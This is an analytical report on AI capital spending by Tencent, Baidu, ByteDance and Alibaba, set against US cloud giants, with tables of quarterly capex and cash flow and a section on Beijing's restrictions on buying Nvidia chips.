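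The Chinese government has more direct leverage over ByteDance in China, where the company has its headquarters, most of its data centres and Douyin, and where the state holds 1% of a ByteDance unit. Officials would find it much harder to bring servers in Johor or Ceará into a national programme, since foreign landlords run many of the buildings and American rules govern the chips, but they could still press managers in Beijing over what those servers do. A shared national model would also take computing power away from the AI strategy to which ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, devotes much of his time. He told the company's AI staff in the autumn of 2026 that it could rival OpenAI and Anthropic by 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

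Washington also has leverage over ByteDance's overseas business, through Nvidia and Qualcomm chips and American banks. Operating abroad therefore gives ByteDance some protection from Beijing but exposes it to Washington, and the November rule makes that tradeoff worse. If Washington enforces the rule strictly, ByteDance will have to spend more of its budget on Chinese chips and on sites such as Ulanqab, where officials allocate the land and influence the price of power. That would put more of its computing within Beijing's reach.

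## Tencent's late surge and Baidu's smaller budget

Tencent held back its capital spending in 2025 while Alibaba and ByteDance raised their budgets, but it overtook Alibaba within a year. From April to September 2025, Tencent booked 32.1 billion yuan, less than half of Alibaba's 70.2 billion. In the same months of 2026, it booked 134.2 billion, against Alibaba's 118.2 billion. Baidu also increased its spending in 2026, but only to about a seventh of Tencent's.

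### Tencent's capex

Tencent spent about 24 billion yuan in 2023. Its capex then tripled to 76.8 billion in 2024 and hardly grew in 2025, when it came to 79.2 billion, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). The quarters varied much more than the annual totals (figures in billions of yuan):

| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 27.5 | 31.9 |
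| April–June | 19.1 | 52.8 |
| July–September | 13.0 | 81.4 |
| October–December | 19.6 | |
| Total | 79.2 | 166.2 (nine months) |

Tencent's capital spending was 36.6 billion yuan in the last three months of 2024, almost half of its total for the year. The company therefore began 2025 with a large stock of new equipment, which made it easier to buy less for a while.

### The 2025 slowdown

In March 2025 Tencent told investors to expect capex of a low-teens percentage of revenue, which would have meant roughly 90 to 100 billion yuan for the year. In November executives said capex would be below that guidance but above the 2024 level. They attributed this to the availability of AI chips and denied any change of strategy, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Capex for the year was 10.5% of revenue.

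Tencent had plenty of money. It reported free cash flow of 58.5 billion yuan for the September quarter, more than four times its capex, and cash exceeding its debts by 102.4 billion yuan (Tencent, 2025).

But chip supply probably does not explain the whole slowdown. According to Tiger Brokers, Tencent's management said the company had enough processors for its own needs and that the shortage mainly limited what it could rent to cloud customers. A company in a greater hurry to train models would have needed more. Alibaba faced the same American rules and spent 31.5 billion yuan that quarter, though it could draw on its own T-Head chips. Tencent seems to have had both a real supply problem and less urgency than its rivals. The accrued figure also exaggerated the slowdown, since Tencent's payments that quarter were about 50% higher.

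### The surge of 2026

Tencent booked 81.4 billion yuan of capex in the September quarter of 2026, or 39% of its revenue, compared with 7% a year earlier. Analysts had expected 55.4 billion, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Tencent's capex rose 179% over nine months.

Tencent said the new computing was for upgrading its Hy models, running WorkBuddy, adding AI to existing products and serving outside cloud customers. Cloud revenue grew 35% in the quarter, partly because Tencent allocated more processors to renting out computing and selling access to models. Higher equipment prices also raised capital spending. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said equipment had been expensive in 2026 and would remain so in 2027, but that prices would fall substantially in 2028.

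Lau's forecast implies that Tencent could buy the same machines for much less if it waited two years. He argues for buying now because Tencent needs the infrastructure to launch AI businesses and can use it afterwards to train later models. In an essay published two days before the results, the company called the shift to AI a matter of survival.

Tencent's new AI products so far earn little compared with what they cost. WorkBuddy's annualized revenue exceeded $500 million in mid-November, according to *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026). That was over twice the revenue of Tencent Meeting, a video-call service launched seven years earlier, but only about 0.8 billion yuan a quarter. Tencent's adjusted operating profit fell 6% to 68.1 billion yuan in the September quarter. Without the new AI products it would have risen 8% to 83.3 billion yuan, so they reduced the quarter's profit by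 about 15 billion yuan.

Management has larger hopes for Xiaowei, an AI assistant inside WeChat. WeChat brings in several hundred billion yuan a year, and executives suggested that an assistant might add 10% or 20% to that, so even the lower figure would be worth tens of billions. However, Xiaowei was still in limited testing in November, with 30 million daily users, and people who ask an assistant for help will not necessarily spend more.

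### From 81.4 billion booked to 65.1 billion paid

In the September quarter of 2026 Tencent booked 16.3 billion yuan more capex than it paid for. Its usual payment terms account for most of the gap. If suppliers deliver evenly through a quarter and Tencent pays after 60 days, it pays for a third of the deliveries in the same quarter and two-thirds in the next. Payments from July to September would then consist of:

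- two-thirds of the June quarter's 52.8 billion, or 35.2 billion;
- one-third of the September quarter's 81.4 billion, or 27.1 billion.

This method gives a total of 62.3 billion yuan, close to the 65.1 billion that Tencent paid. The method is rough, since it gives 15 billion for the last quarter of 2025, when Tencent paid 22.4 billion, and land and buildings do not follow the payment terms for servers. But it shows why payments lag behind capex when spending is rising and can exceed capex after spending falls. It also implies that Tencent still owed about 54 billion yuan for the September quarter's deliveries, most of it due before the end of the year.

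When Tencent pays for computing in advance, its cash position looks worse at the start of the contract and better as the contract runs.

### Near-peak payments through 2027

On the November earnings call, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said that payments for capex had peaked and would fluctuate around that level through 2027 before probably declining. He expected prepayments to fall because Tencent had signed long-term contracts, and said they might reverse in some quarters. Tencent's cash-flow figures separate prepayments from cash capex, and the forecast makes more sense if the two are different, though Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) uses "prepayments" as another name for cash capex.

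If Tencent paid 65 billion yuan each quarter of 2027, the year's total would be 260 billion, more than three times its capex in 2025. Tencent could afford that. Before prepayments, its operations brought in about 89 billion yuan in the September quarter, enough to cover capex, media content and leases with 16.9 billion left over.

Tencent could not also keep rewarding shareholders as it did in 2025, when it spent about 73 billion yuan on buybacks and 38 billion on dividends, because a surplus of 16.9 billion a quarter comes to only 68 billion a year. It would have to cut buybacks, borrow or sell investments. Its stakes in listed companies were worth 673 billion yuan at the end of 2025. *腾讯三季度资本开支升至814亿元，大额算力预付款拖累自由现金流* (韦, 2026) reports that Tencent went from 58.2 billion yuan of net cash in June to 13.7 billion of net debt in September, mainly because of large purchases of computing power.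 Net sales of investments brought in 8.4 billion yuan over the same period.

The spending will reduce Tencent's profits for longer than it reduces cash flow, because the company spreads the cost of a server over the server's working life. Depreciation of property and equipment was 12.0 billion yuan in the September quarter, up from 7.3 billion a year earlier, and it will keep rising as Tencent starts using the new servers. Lau nevertheless promised a marked improvement in the company's finances in 2028, when it will have completed the commitments it made for 2026 and 2027. Keeping that promise depends on the AI products growing a great deal by then and on Tencent not needing another round of buying to keep up with its rivals.

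### Why chip limits affect training more than inference

Washington's new limits reduce Chinese companies' access to advanced computing abroad, whether they rent it or build their own data centres. Lau thinks this will hold back training more than inference, which is technically plausible.

Thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange results, so one slow chip or poor connection can hold up the rest. A company running a finished model can split users' requests among many smaller groups of chips, and weaker processors will do if it has enough of them and the model is efficient. Mitchell gave Hy4 flash, a cheaper version of Tencent's latest model, as an example. He said domestic chips were processing far more tokens than Tencent had expected a year earlier, and that he had not yet seen the restrictions harm the cloud business.

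Tencent has an incentive to reassure cloud customers, but WorkBuddy's very heavy daily use gives its claim some support. Training and inference may not stay separate, however. If Tencent's next model is late, its domestic chips will serve an older model while foreign competitors offer newer ones, and customers may leave even though the service runs well.

Tencent has no in-house chip business comparable to Alibaba's or Baidu's. It is the largest shareholder in Enflame, a small chip designer that made about 78% of its direct sales to Tencent in 2025, according to 东方财富网. But Tencent needs far more processors than Enflame is likely to supply.

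### Baidu's capex

Baidu was the first of China's large internet companies to answer ChatGPT, launching its Ernie Bot in March 2023. That year it spent about 11 billion yuan on capex, nearly half as much as Tencent. Its capex fell to about 8 billion in 2024, then came to about 10 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The increase in 2026 was large by Baidu's standards (figures in billions of yuan):

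| Quarter | Capex | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 3.8 | −0.9 | −4.7 |
| July–September 2025 | 3.4 | 1.3 | about −2 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.4 | 3.4 | −8.0 |
| July–September 2026 | 7.3 | 2.6 | −4.7 |

The figures for April–June come from iTiger's *Baidu's AI Segment Generates 12.5 Billion Yuan in Q2 Revenue*. Capex for both September quarters excludes iQIYI, Baidu's video-streaming subsidiary, which spends very little on servers. All the other figures for the September 2026 quarter also exclude iQIYI.

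Some of Baidu's expansion may have come through leases. The value of its leased assets rose from 9.3 billion yuan at the start of 2026 to 25.3 billion at the end of September, and Baidu did not say what it had leased. If the increase is mostly data centres or servers, Baidu added considerably more computing than its capex suggests. The balance sheet in Baidu (2026) shows that leased assets doubled in the first half of the year while the rent Baidu still owed barely rose, so it had probably paid for most of the new leases in advance.

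### How an early leader fell behind

Baidu's advertising business used to pay for its research. Advertising revenue fell 22% to 11.9 billion yuan in the September quarter of 2026. 凤凰网 reports that Baidu blamed weakness in its newer AI advertising on the economy, competition and its own decision to put users' experience of AI search ahead of short-term income. Baidu needs AI search to compete, but an AI answer leaves less room for paid links, which reduces the money Baidu has to invest. The Baidu app's monthly users fell from 679 million in December 2025 to 604 million in September 2026.

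Cloud computing has replaced most of the lost revenue but not the profit. Revenue from AI cloud infrastructure was 8.2 billion yuan, nearly double that of a year earlier but down from 8.8 billion in the March quarter. Revenue from renting out AI processors rose 191%, while revenue from AI applications did not grow. A cloud company has to buy chips and electricity for each additional customer. Excluding iQIYI, Baidu's gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) fell from 47.3% to 39.4% in a year, and its adjusted operating profit was only 1.7 billion yuan.

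A write-down of past investment has given Baidu another reason to spend carefully. It wrote 16.2 billion yuan off its long-lived assets in the September quarter of 2025, according to Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026). That was more than its capital spending for the first nine months of that year.

Baidu could still afford a much larger budget for a while. It held 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments at the end of September, more than five times its bank loans, although those loans had doubled since December. But its shareholders have little appetite for risky spending. In mid-November the stock market valued the company at about HK$194 billion (168 billion yuan), less than its cash and investments before subtracting debts. Baidu has responded by authorising up to $5 billion of share buybacks through 2028 and planning its first dividend. Its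 finance chief, He Haijian, promised to spend prudently and focus on returns.

Some investors also worry that Baidu's models have fallen behind those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Baidu points out that its Ernie 5.5 Flash preview ranked second among open models on a web-development leaderboard. But one good ranking is weak evidence that Baidu has kept up, since customers were much less enthusiastic about the preview than about earlier Ernie releases.

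### Kunlun chips

Baidu's strongest asset in a chip shortage may be its chip unit, Kunlunxin. Baidu announced its first Kunlun processor in 2018, long before the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China. In April 2025 it said it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800 chips that could train large models. Baidu had planned to launch its next chip, the M100 for inference, early in 2026, but by November it expected the chip to be ready for mass production only by the end of the year, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026).

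Baidu's use of its own Kunlun chips makes its capex harder to compare with Tencent's. Like Alibaba with its T-Head chips, Baidu avoids paying an outside seller's profit. A yuan of Baidu's capex may therefore buy more computing than a yuan of Tencent's, at least where the Kunlun chips can do the same work.

In January 2026 Baidu announced a plan to spin off its chip unit, Kunlunxin, and list it separately. Management expects the listing to show that Kunlunxin is worth more than Baidu's depressed share price reflects. The listing would also give Kunlunxin its own source of capital and might make it a more acceptable supplier to Baidu's competitors, including ByteDance, which has considered buying its chips. Selling to them would bring in money but could leave fewer chips for Baidu, because Kunlunxin, like every other Chinese chip designer, has to compete for manufacturing capacity.

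### Explaining the gap between the two companies

Much of the gap in capex reflects the companies' sizes. From April to September 2026, Tencent's capex was 7.2 times Baidu's and its revenue was 6.6 times as large. Tencent spent about 33% of its revenue on capex and Baidu about 30%. Baidu had far less cash to support that spending, and its operating cash flow covered only about a third of its capex over those six months. In 2023, Baidu spent about twice as large a share of its revenue on capex as Tencent did. It fell behind because Tencent's games, advertising and payments kept growing while Baidu's main business shrank.

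Chip supply explains the timing of Tencent's spending better than it explains the gap between Tencent's budget and Baidu's. Baidu has its own chips, which may have helped its cloud grow, but its budget is still far smaller than Tencent's. Demand also matters, because Tencent can use new processors in WorkBuddy, WeChat, its advertising system and its cloud, whereas Baidu's AI applications have stopped growing and its search audience is shrinking.

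State policy accounts for little of the difference in total spending. Pony Ma attended Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025 and Robin Li did not, yet Tencent's capex fell in each of the next two quarters. Baidu has much of what Beijing says it wants, including domestic chips and driverless cars, but it has the smallest budget of the four companies. Tencent's charitable and social programmes, which it expanded during the earlier regulatory crackdown, cost 2.6 billion yuan in 2025, about 3% of its capex, which was too little to crowd out spending on servers.

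Officials have more influence over what the companies can buy. Tencent cited the availability of chips to explain its 2025 spending, but did not distinguish between Washington's export rules and Beijing's reluctance to admit Nvidia products, both of which reduced supply. Lau now expects every Chinese company to rely eventually on domestic chips, and Tencent's executives think the latest American restrictions will speed that up. This shift would help Kunlunxin, which gains potential customers whenever either government keeps Nvidia out. It would help Baidu's own AI budget much less, unless Kunlunxin's profits grow quickly enough to replace what the search business has lost.

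## How the spending compares with that of US cloud companies

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will spend about seven times as much on capital projects in 2026 as Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu, a ratio that has hardly changed since 2024. It would fall to about five if ByteDance spent the $70 billion that its executives have discussed. Whether China seems to be catching up therefore depends heavily on ByteDance's budget, which the private company has not published.

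### The totals since 2023

The table converts yuan at 6.7 to the dollar, the rate in Alibaba's September 2026 accounts, as 陈 reported them. Using one rate for every year keeps currency movements out of the growth figures but makes the older Chinese totals slightly larger than they were at the exchange rates of the time. Amounts are in billions of dollars. R means reported, E estimated and P planned.

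| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 5 (E) | 11 (E) | 18 (E) | 29 (E) |
| Tencent | 4 (R) | 11 (R) | 12 (R) | 37 (E) |
| Baidu | 2 (R) | 1 (R) | 2 (E) | 5 (E) |
| ByteDance | no figure | 12 (E) | 23 (E) | 30 (P), or up to 70 (discussed) |
| Chinese total | 10, without ByteDance | 35 | 55 | 101, or up to 141 |
| Four US companies | 150 (R) | 250 (R) | 410 (R) | 720–740 (P) |
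| US total ÷ Chinese total | 15, without ByteDance | 7.1 | 7.5 | 7.2, or 5.2 |
| US total ÷ Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 15 | 11 | 13 | 10 |

Some columns do not add up because of rounding. Alibaba's accounting year ends in March, so its calendar totals include estimates for missing quarters. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, puts Alibaba's capex for the year to March 2026 at 126 billion yuan, compared with the 123 billion derived from Alibaba's cash flow. The difference is too small to affect the ratios. The 2026 estimates for the three listed Chinese companies assume that each company's spending in the last quarter equals its spending in the September quarter.

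The US plans for 2026 come from company guidance. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the range of $720–740 billion, and the ratios use its midpoint. The 2024 total is calculated from the same paper, which puts the four companies' spending in the September quarter of 2026 at $210 billion, or 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion in 2024, according to Invezz, and may now spend twice as much as the four Chinese companies together.

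The ByteDance figures are the least reliable in the table. A Chinese broker estimated the company's 2024 spending at 80 billion yuan and thought this nearly matched the other three companies' combined spending, but after a very large final quarter those three had spent almost twice that amount. For 2026, the $30 billion figure is the plan reported in May, and ByteDance has not publicly confirmed either that or the $70 billion figure. If it spent $50 billion, the ratio would be six.

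### Whether the gap is narrowing

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have increased their spending faster than the US companies since 2025. In the September quarter of 2025 the four US companies outspent the three Chinese companies by about 16 to one. By the June quarter of 2026 the ratio was below nine, but it rose to ten in the September quarter, when US spending grew 22% from the previous quarter and Chinese spending grew about 6%. Because Tencent held back in 2025, a comparison that starts late that year makes the Chinese recovery look stronger than one that starts in 2024.

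The gap in dollars keeps widening. The four US companies spent about $215 billion more than the four Chinese ones in 2024 and about $355 billion more in 2025. In 2026 the difference will be about $630 billion, or $590 billion if ByteDance spends at its ceiling.

Other forecasters' ratios vary with the companies they include. Goldman Sachs, quoted in Wallstreetcn's *AI大战*, expected about $100 billion from the same four Chinese companies in 2026 and more than $750 billion from five American ones, including Oracle. The credit-rating agency Moody's expected China's leading technology companies to spend about $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, up from $65 billion in 2025, according to 财新网's *穆迪：中国云厂商AI资本支出暴增 仍低于美国同行* (2026). The gap between the two forecasts for China is about as large as the uncertainty over ByteDance's spending, though Moody's may also have counted more companies.

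The ratio of US to Chinese spending is more likely to rise than fall in 2027. Fitzgerald expects the four US companies to spend around $1 trillion, an increase of about 37%. Rhodium Group forecast 39% growth for a wider group of Chinese companies, which would keep the ratio almost unchanged. But Rhodium published that forecast in September, two months before Washington restricted remote computing. Alibaba has since warned that it may cut its plans, and Tencent expects its payments to stay near their present level.

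### Effort measured against revenue and cash

A company with higher sales can spend more without trying any harder. The investment bank Jefferies compared capital spending with revenue, and 金融界 reported the results:

| Measure | Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | US cloud companies |
|---|---|---|
| Capex as a share of total revenue, June quarter 2026 | 25% | 33% |
| Capex as a share of cloud revenue, June quarter 2026 | 176% | 130% |
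| Capex as a share of cloud revenue, previous four quarters | 111% | 119% |
| Growth in capex from a year earlier, June quarter 2026 | 105% | 88% |
| Growth in capex, previous four quarters | 30% | 76% |

The American companies spend a larger share of their total revenue on capex. When capex is compared with cloud revenue instead, the result depends on the period, because Alibaba bought an unusually large amount of equipment in the June quarter. In the September quarter, the three Chinese companies' capex was about 28% of their revenue. Alibaba spent 19%, Baidu 29% (excluding its video subsidiary iQIYI) and Tencent 39%.

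ByteDance lowers the group's capital spending as a share of revenue unless it spends near its ceiling. If its revenue in the second half of 2026 matches the $120 billion of the first, a $30 billion budget would be about 13% of its annual revenue and a $70 billion budget 29%. The four companies together would spend a little under a fifth of their revenue with the smaller ByteDance budget and about a quarter with the larger.

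The comparison changes when capex is measured against operating cash flow, since much of Alibaba's revenue comes from retailing with thin margins. Alibaba's operations generated 15.7 billion yuan in cash in the September quarter, less than 6% of its sales. Tencent and Baidu each generated 2.6 billion, so the three companies together spent more than six times their operating cash flow on capex. Most of that ratio comes from Tencent's advance payments for computing. Without them, it would have been about 1.3.

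The US companies are close to the same limit. Microsoft's operations brought in almost $183 billion in its latest fiscal year, and its capex plan for calendar 2026 equals about 93% of that. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the September quarter. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the previous twelve months was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. The Chinese companies are therefore spending at least as much relative to their cash flow as the US companies, and their totals are lower mainly because their businesses are smaller.

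The American companies can borrow more easily than their Chinese counterparts. In Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright calculated that five US companies raised a net $163 billion from debt, mostly long-term bonds, in the first half of 2026, compared with $90 billion in all of 2025. Chinese AI companies depend more on bank loans and share sales. Stan reported that Wright expects finance to limit China's build-out more than chips in the long run. The evidence from late 2026 does not fit that forecast well, since banks offered ByteDance 50% more than it had asked for and Tencent's president blamed chips for holding back training. Finance could still become the tighter limit if share prices fall or Chinese chip factories catch up with demand.

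Chinese companies also earn less from their AI models. Rhodium put the annualized revenue of all Chinese AI models at about $10.7 billion, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report between them. The Chinese revenue equals less than 8% of the 2026 capex in Rhodium's survey, while the two American companies' revenue equals around 13% of the roughly $800 billion of US data-centre investment.

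Jefferies nevertheless thinks the US cloud companies may face the greater risk, because Chinese companies can recover their spending through better advertising and shopping recommendations and lower research costs, whereas American companies rely more on selling cloud services. Tencent's results support this view. Its advertising revenue grew 19% in the September quarter, which the company attributed partly to AI. Baidu is a counterexample, because its AI search has reduced the space for paid links. Jefferies also understates how much Alphabet and Meta use AI in their advertising.

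### What a dollar of capex buys

Goldman attributes part of the spending gap to cheaper Chinese data centres. Moody's found that data centres cost less to build per megawatt in China, partly because land and construction are cheap. But buildings take up less of an AI budget than the equipment inside them. In the September quarter, Alphabet put about 65% of its technical investment into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centres.

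If a Chinese company could build data centres at half the American price but paid the same for servers, a project that cost Alphabet $100 million would cost it $82.5 million, because only the $35 million for the data centre would shrink. Each dollar would buy about 21% more. If the company had to use chips that delivered a fifth less computing per dollar, however, it would need about $81 million of servers to match Alphabet's $65 million. The total would then be almost $99 million, which would wipe out nearly all the saving. The disadvantage would be greater if the weaker chips also needed more floor space and power.

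The shortfall is likely to be larger for training than for inference. A chip's price also excludes the engineering time needed to adapt software written for Nvidia. Executives and analysts quoted in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) warned that switching could slow the development of Chinese models. Four people familiar with the plans told the same publication that all three companies were still moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets. Tencent was considering moving as much as half. If these plans go ahead, a yuan of AI capex may buy less training capacity in 2027 than in 2026, even if the number of processors rises.

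Higher memory chip prices have made servers more expensive in both China and the United States, so growth in spending overstates growth in each country's computing capacity. The ratio of Chinese to US spending is less distorted because prices rose in both countries. A buyer with long-term supply contracts may pay less than one that buys late, but the published budgets do not show which companies have the better contracts.

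Cheap electricity lowers Chinese companies' running costs, but it doesn't let them build more with the same capex. Their more immediate advantage is construction speed. Everlyn and colleagues found that Chinese builders routinely complete a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, with few power or labour shortages. Microsoft, by contrast, cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. A server is worth more if it starts running six months earlier, particularly when better chips will soon replace it. But fast construction is much less useful to a company that can't get chips for its finished data centres.

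Leasing affects the totals for both Chinese and American companies. ByteDance leases nearly all its data-centre space in China, but American companies also lease heavily, and Moody's put the existing and future data-centre lease commitments of six of them at about $1.2 trillion, according to Caixin Global (2026). Fitzgerald's total for Amazon includes finance leases, which resemble buying in instalments. Leasing therefore doesn't clearly favour either country in the table, though it makes ByteDance's budget look small beside the budgets of companies that own more of their buildings.

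Everlyn and colleagues expect the data-centre capacity that Chinese hyperscalers lease overseas to double from about two gigawatts in 2026 to nearly four in 2029. Some press accounts give four gigawatts as the current figure. The estimate excludes hundreds of thousands of processors that the companies rent from Western clouds. Overseas computing may have a large effect on training for the amount of money involved. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, warned that without it, the time between its major releases could increase from six months to more than a year.

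### Huawei, the state telecoms companies and other absentees

Huawei and the three state-owned telecoms companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, also build AI data centres. The telecoms companies own about a third of China's data-centre capacity. Rhodium included all four in its forecast of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure spending in 2026.

ByteDance is not on Rhodium's list of thirteen companies, but Tian and Wright name its larger budget as the biggest contributor to growth in 2026. Rhodium's total therefore probably includes ByteDance, and if so, adding its budget would count it twice. Subtracting the four companies' $101 billion from the total leaves about $38 billion for Huawei, the telecoms companies and some smaller businesses. This remainder is rough because the table counts all capex and Rhodium counts only AI infrastructure.

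An earlier estimate supports a remainder of roughly that size. Researchers at Renmin University expected the large technology companies and the three telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, 180 billion more than in 2024, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. That is about 120 billion yuan ($18 billion) more than the table shows for the four private companies in 2025.

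Using Rhodium's total would reduce the 2026 ratio from 7.2 to 5.3, but the table also leaves out large American spenders. SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, plans capex of up to $88 billion, nearly as much as the four Chinese companies combined. Adding it raises the ratio back to six. Rhodium estimates that China's AI build-out is 15–20% the size of America's, a ratio of between five and almost seven.

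Rhodium had put the ratio of US to Chinese data-centre investment in 2025 at about ten, according to BOFIT. Part of the fall from ten to six is real, since Chinese spending roughly doubled in 2026. But the definitions may also have changed between the estimates, so the actual fall was probably smaller.

### Estimates of national computing capacity

Measured by the power capacity of its data centres, China is much closer to the United States than its spending suggests:

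| Estimate | Method | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, mid-2025 | Installed data-centre capacity | | 60% of the US level | 1.7 |
| International Energy Agency, end of 2025 | Data-centre capacity by country | 52 GW | 28 GW | 1.9 |
| Everlyn and colleagues, 2026 | Count of individual buildings | 56 GW | over 24 GW | up to 2.3 |

The estimates for China differ by several gigawatts even though the higher one is older. Counting buildings can miss small sites, while national totals may include empty space. Everlyn and colleagues also track about 20 gigawatts of Chinese projects with delivery dates and another 30 that companies have announced without firm schedules. The International Energy Agency expects the United States to reach 100 gigawatts by 2030 and China 67. That would lower the ratio of US to Chinese capacity to 1.5 but widen the gap from 24 gigawatts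 to 33.

None of these figures measures AI computing directly. China's telecoms companies built many of its data centres for websites, storage and ordinary business software, and much of the space is vacant. If AI and other high-performance facilities account for 39% of capacity, as Rystad Energy estimates, China has roughly 9 to 11 gigawatts of them. How much computing they provide also depends on their chips, because a gigawatt of recent Nvidia processors can do far more work than a gigawatt of older or less efficient ones.

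Recent spending is a better guide, since AI processors age quickly and companies bought most of those now in use after 2022. From 2023 to 2026, the table's US companies will have spent about $1.54 trillion and the Chinese companies about $200 billion, a ratio of nearly eight. Two adjustments give a plausible range for the AI computing installed in each country:

- The ratio falls to about five if ByteDance spends $70 billion in 2026 and Huawei, the telecoms companies and similar builders have added another $67 billion since 2024. This leaves out the equivalent American companies, so it flatters China.
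- The ratio rises to about ten if ByteDance spends $30 billion and Chinese companies get a quarter less computing for each dollar. This leaves out Huawei and the telecoms companies.

A range of five to ten is wide but more informative than the two-to-one ratio of data-centre capacity. It is based on the assumption that a similar share of spending went on AI in both countries, which is uncertain because Amazon's budget includes warehouses and Tencent's includes offices. Part of the calculation would also leave out stockpiled and smuggled chips.

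Overseas data centres make national totals harder to interpret. A data centre that ByteDance leases in Malaysia counts towards Malaysia's capacity, but ByteDance's capex may include the servers inside it. Two gigawatts of overseas leases equal about a fifth of China's estimated domestic AI and high-performance capacity. Chinese companies can therefore use more AI computing than is located in China, at least until the American licensing rule takes full effect.

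## Government control over which AI chips the firms buy

In the first half of 2026, the US government was ready to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to Chinese companies, the companies wanted to buy it, and Nvidia had built large numbers for them. Hardly any reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government kept them out. This is the clearest case of Chinese officials overruling private companies' AI spending plans. At most other times, American export controls and the Chinese companies' own chip businesses have pushed spending in the same direction as official policy, so it is hard to tell how much effect the policy had.

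### From the H20 to the RTX PRO 5500

Beijing began restricting Nvidia's chips in the summer of 2025 and started to relent about a year later:

| Date | Chinese body | Step | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | CAC | Summons Nvidia over the H20's security | Public notice |
| August 2025 | CAC, NDRC and MIIT | Question companies about H20 orders | Reported guidance |
| September 2025 | CAC | Tells companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D | Reported instruction |
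| October 2025 | Customs | Steps up checks for Nvidia chips at ports | Reported campaign |
| November 2025 | Unnamed regulators | Exclude foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres | Reported guidance |
| January 2026 | Customs and other officials | Stop H200 imports and tell companies to buy only if necessary | Reported instruction |
| July–August 2026 | NDRC | Approves limited H200 purchases case by case | Reported approvals |
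| September 2026 | MIIT | Asks for plans to buy the RTX PRO 5500 and signals approval | Reported signal |

The CAC announced its summons to Nvidia, the American seller, and in September 2025 the market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law. But only anonymous sources have described what officials told the Chinese buyers, and their accounts differ. In August 2025 Reuters reported that officials had questioned Tencent and ByteDance about the H20 without ordering them to stop buying it. The Information reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend their purchases. Officials may have said different things in different meetings, or a company may have taken a strong hint as an order.

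Nvidia weakened its H20 chip to comply with American export limits. Washington halted sales of the chip in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow them again. Chinese officials then asked buyers why they could not use domestic chips instead. According to the Financial Times, the officials were partly reacting to the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

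The RTX Pro 6000D was another chip made for the Chinese market, mainly for inference. The Financial Times reported that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands before the CAC intervened. Officials had first asked Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu how their processors compared with the ones Nvidia could sell in China, and concluded that the domestic chips were good enough. Alibaba and Baidu had a commercial interest in that conclusion, since they sell chips as well as buy them. The order may also have changed less than it seems. Reuters had just reported that some large companies had decided against buying the chip because they found it too expensive for its performance.

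The guidance on state-funded data centres went further, covering every foreign AI chip. Reuters reported that regulators had told new projects with any state money to use only Chinese chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on those further along. Reuters could not establish whether the guidance applied nationwide.

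A private company can avoid that condition by refusing public money, but this is difficult in practice because most Chinese data centres have had some state support and ByteDance leases nearly all its domestic space from other operators. Regulators also seem willing to act without citing a subsidy. Later in November 2025, The Information reported that they had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres.

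### How officials stop an order

Suppose a company wants 10,000 H200s for a mainland data centre. At about $20,000 each, the price ByteDance expected to pay, the order is worth $200 million. It has to pass several checks:

1. Washington must license the sale. President Trump agreed to this in December 2025 in exchange for 25% of the price, and about ten Chinese companies had licences by May 2026.
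2. The company tells Chinese officials how many chips it needs and why. The NDRC then decides on that purchase alone, under no published standard.
3. Officials may attach conditions. They have told buyers to keep most of their chips outside the mainland, and in December 2025 Reuters reported a proposal to make companies buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with every H200.
4. Customs officers must let the shipment in. In January 2026, according to Reuters, they told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted.

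Customs checks make the guidance close to a ban. A company might get away with ignoring a warning from the CAC if it could still import the chips, but customs officers can stop them at the border. Smugglers do bring Nvidia chips into China, though a listed company would run a large risk by buying $200 million worth from them. Officials also control permits, land and share listings, which matter far more to the companies than one order of processors.

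Questioning the firms gives the government useful information even when it approves the purchase. A company that explains why it needs 10,000 H200s has to reveal something about what it plans to train and where Chinese chips fall short. Officials could use those answers to judge domestic chipmakers' claims, which they accepted rather readily in 2025.

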